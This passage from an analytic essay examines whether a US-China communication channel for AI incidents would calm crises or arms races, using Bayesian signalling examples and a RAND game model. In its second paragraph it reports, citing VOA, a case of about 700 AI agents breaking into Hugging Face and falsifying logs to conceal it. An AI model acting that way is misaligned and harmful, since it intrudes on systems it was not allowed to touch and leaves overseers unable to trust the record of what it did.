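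A message calms a rival only if the rival has reason to believe it. Suppose an American AI agent disables part of a Chinese power grid, and Beijing at first thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. Suppose also that Washington would report 90% of accidents, but would falsely claim an accident after 40% of attacks. If Washington says it was an accident, Beijing's estimate that it was one should rise from 50% to 69%. If Washington would make that claim as often after an attack as after an accident, the message should not change Beijing's estimate.

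With the same numbers, if no message came, Beijing's estimate of the chance that the incident was an accident would fall to 14%. A government that had failed to notice its own accident could therefore look guilty. This is a realistic danger. VOA cites a case in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. A channel needs fast reporting by companies and evidence that an attacker could not easily fake.

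The effect on arms race stability is weaker and could be positive or negative. A channel doesn't change the winner's advantage, the capability gap or the time saved by cutting corners. It might slow the race indirectly if both countries used it to report their own failures. Each would find it harder to believe that only its rival was careless, which would reduce Tan's saviour premium. But each has reason to hide failures that reveal what its systems can do, and Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

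A successful channel could also make racing more attractive. The shared danger in the RAND model, *c*, includes war between great powers. If the channel made war less likely and lowered *c* from 1.8 to 1.4, *c* would fall below the 1.6 that a country gains from speed, and the coordination game would become a prisoner's dilemma. That would be a loss if the two governments were close to trusting each other. If they were going to race anyway, the channel would be worth having, because each would expect 4.6 from the race instead of 4.2.
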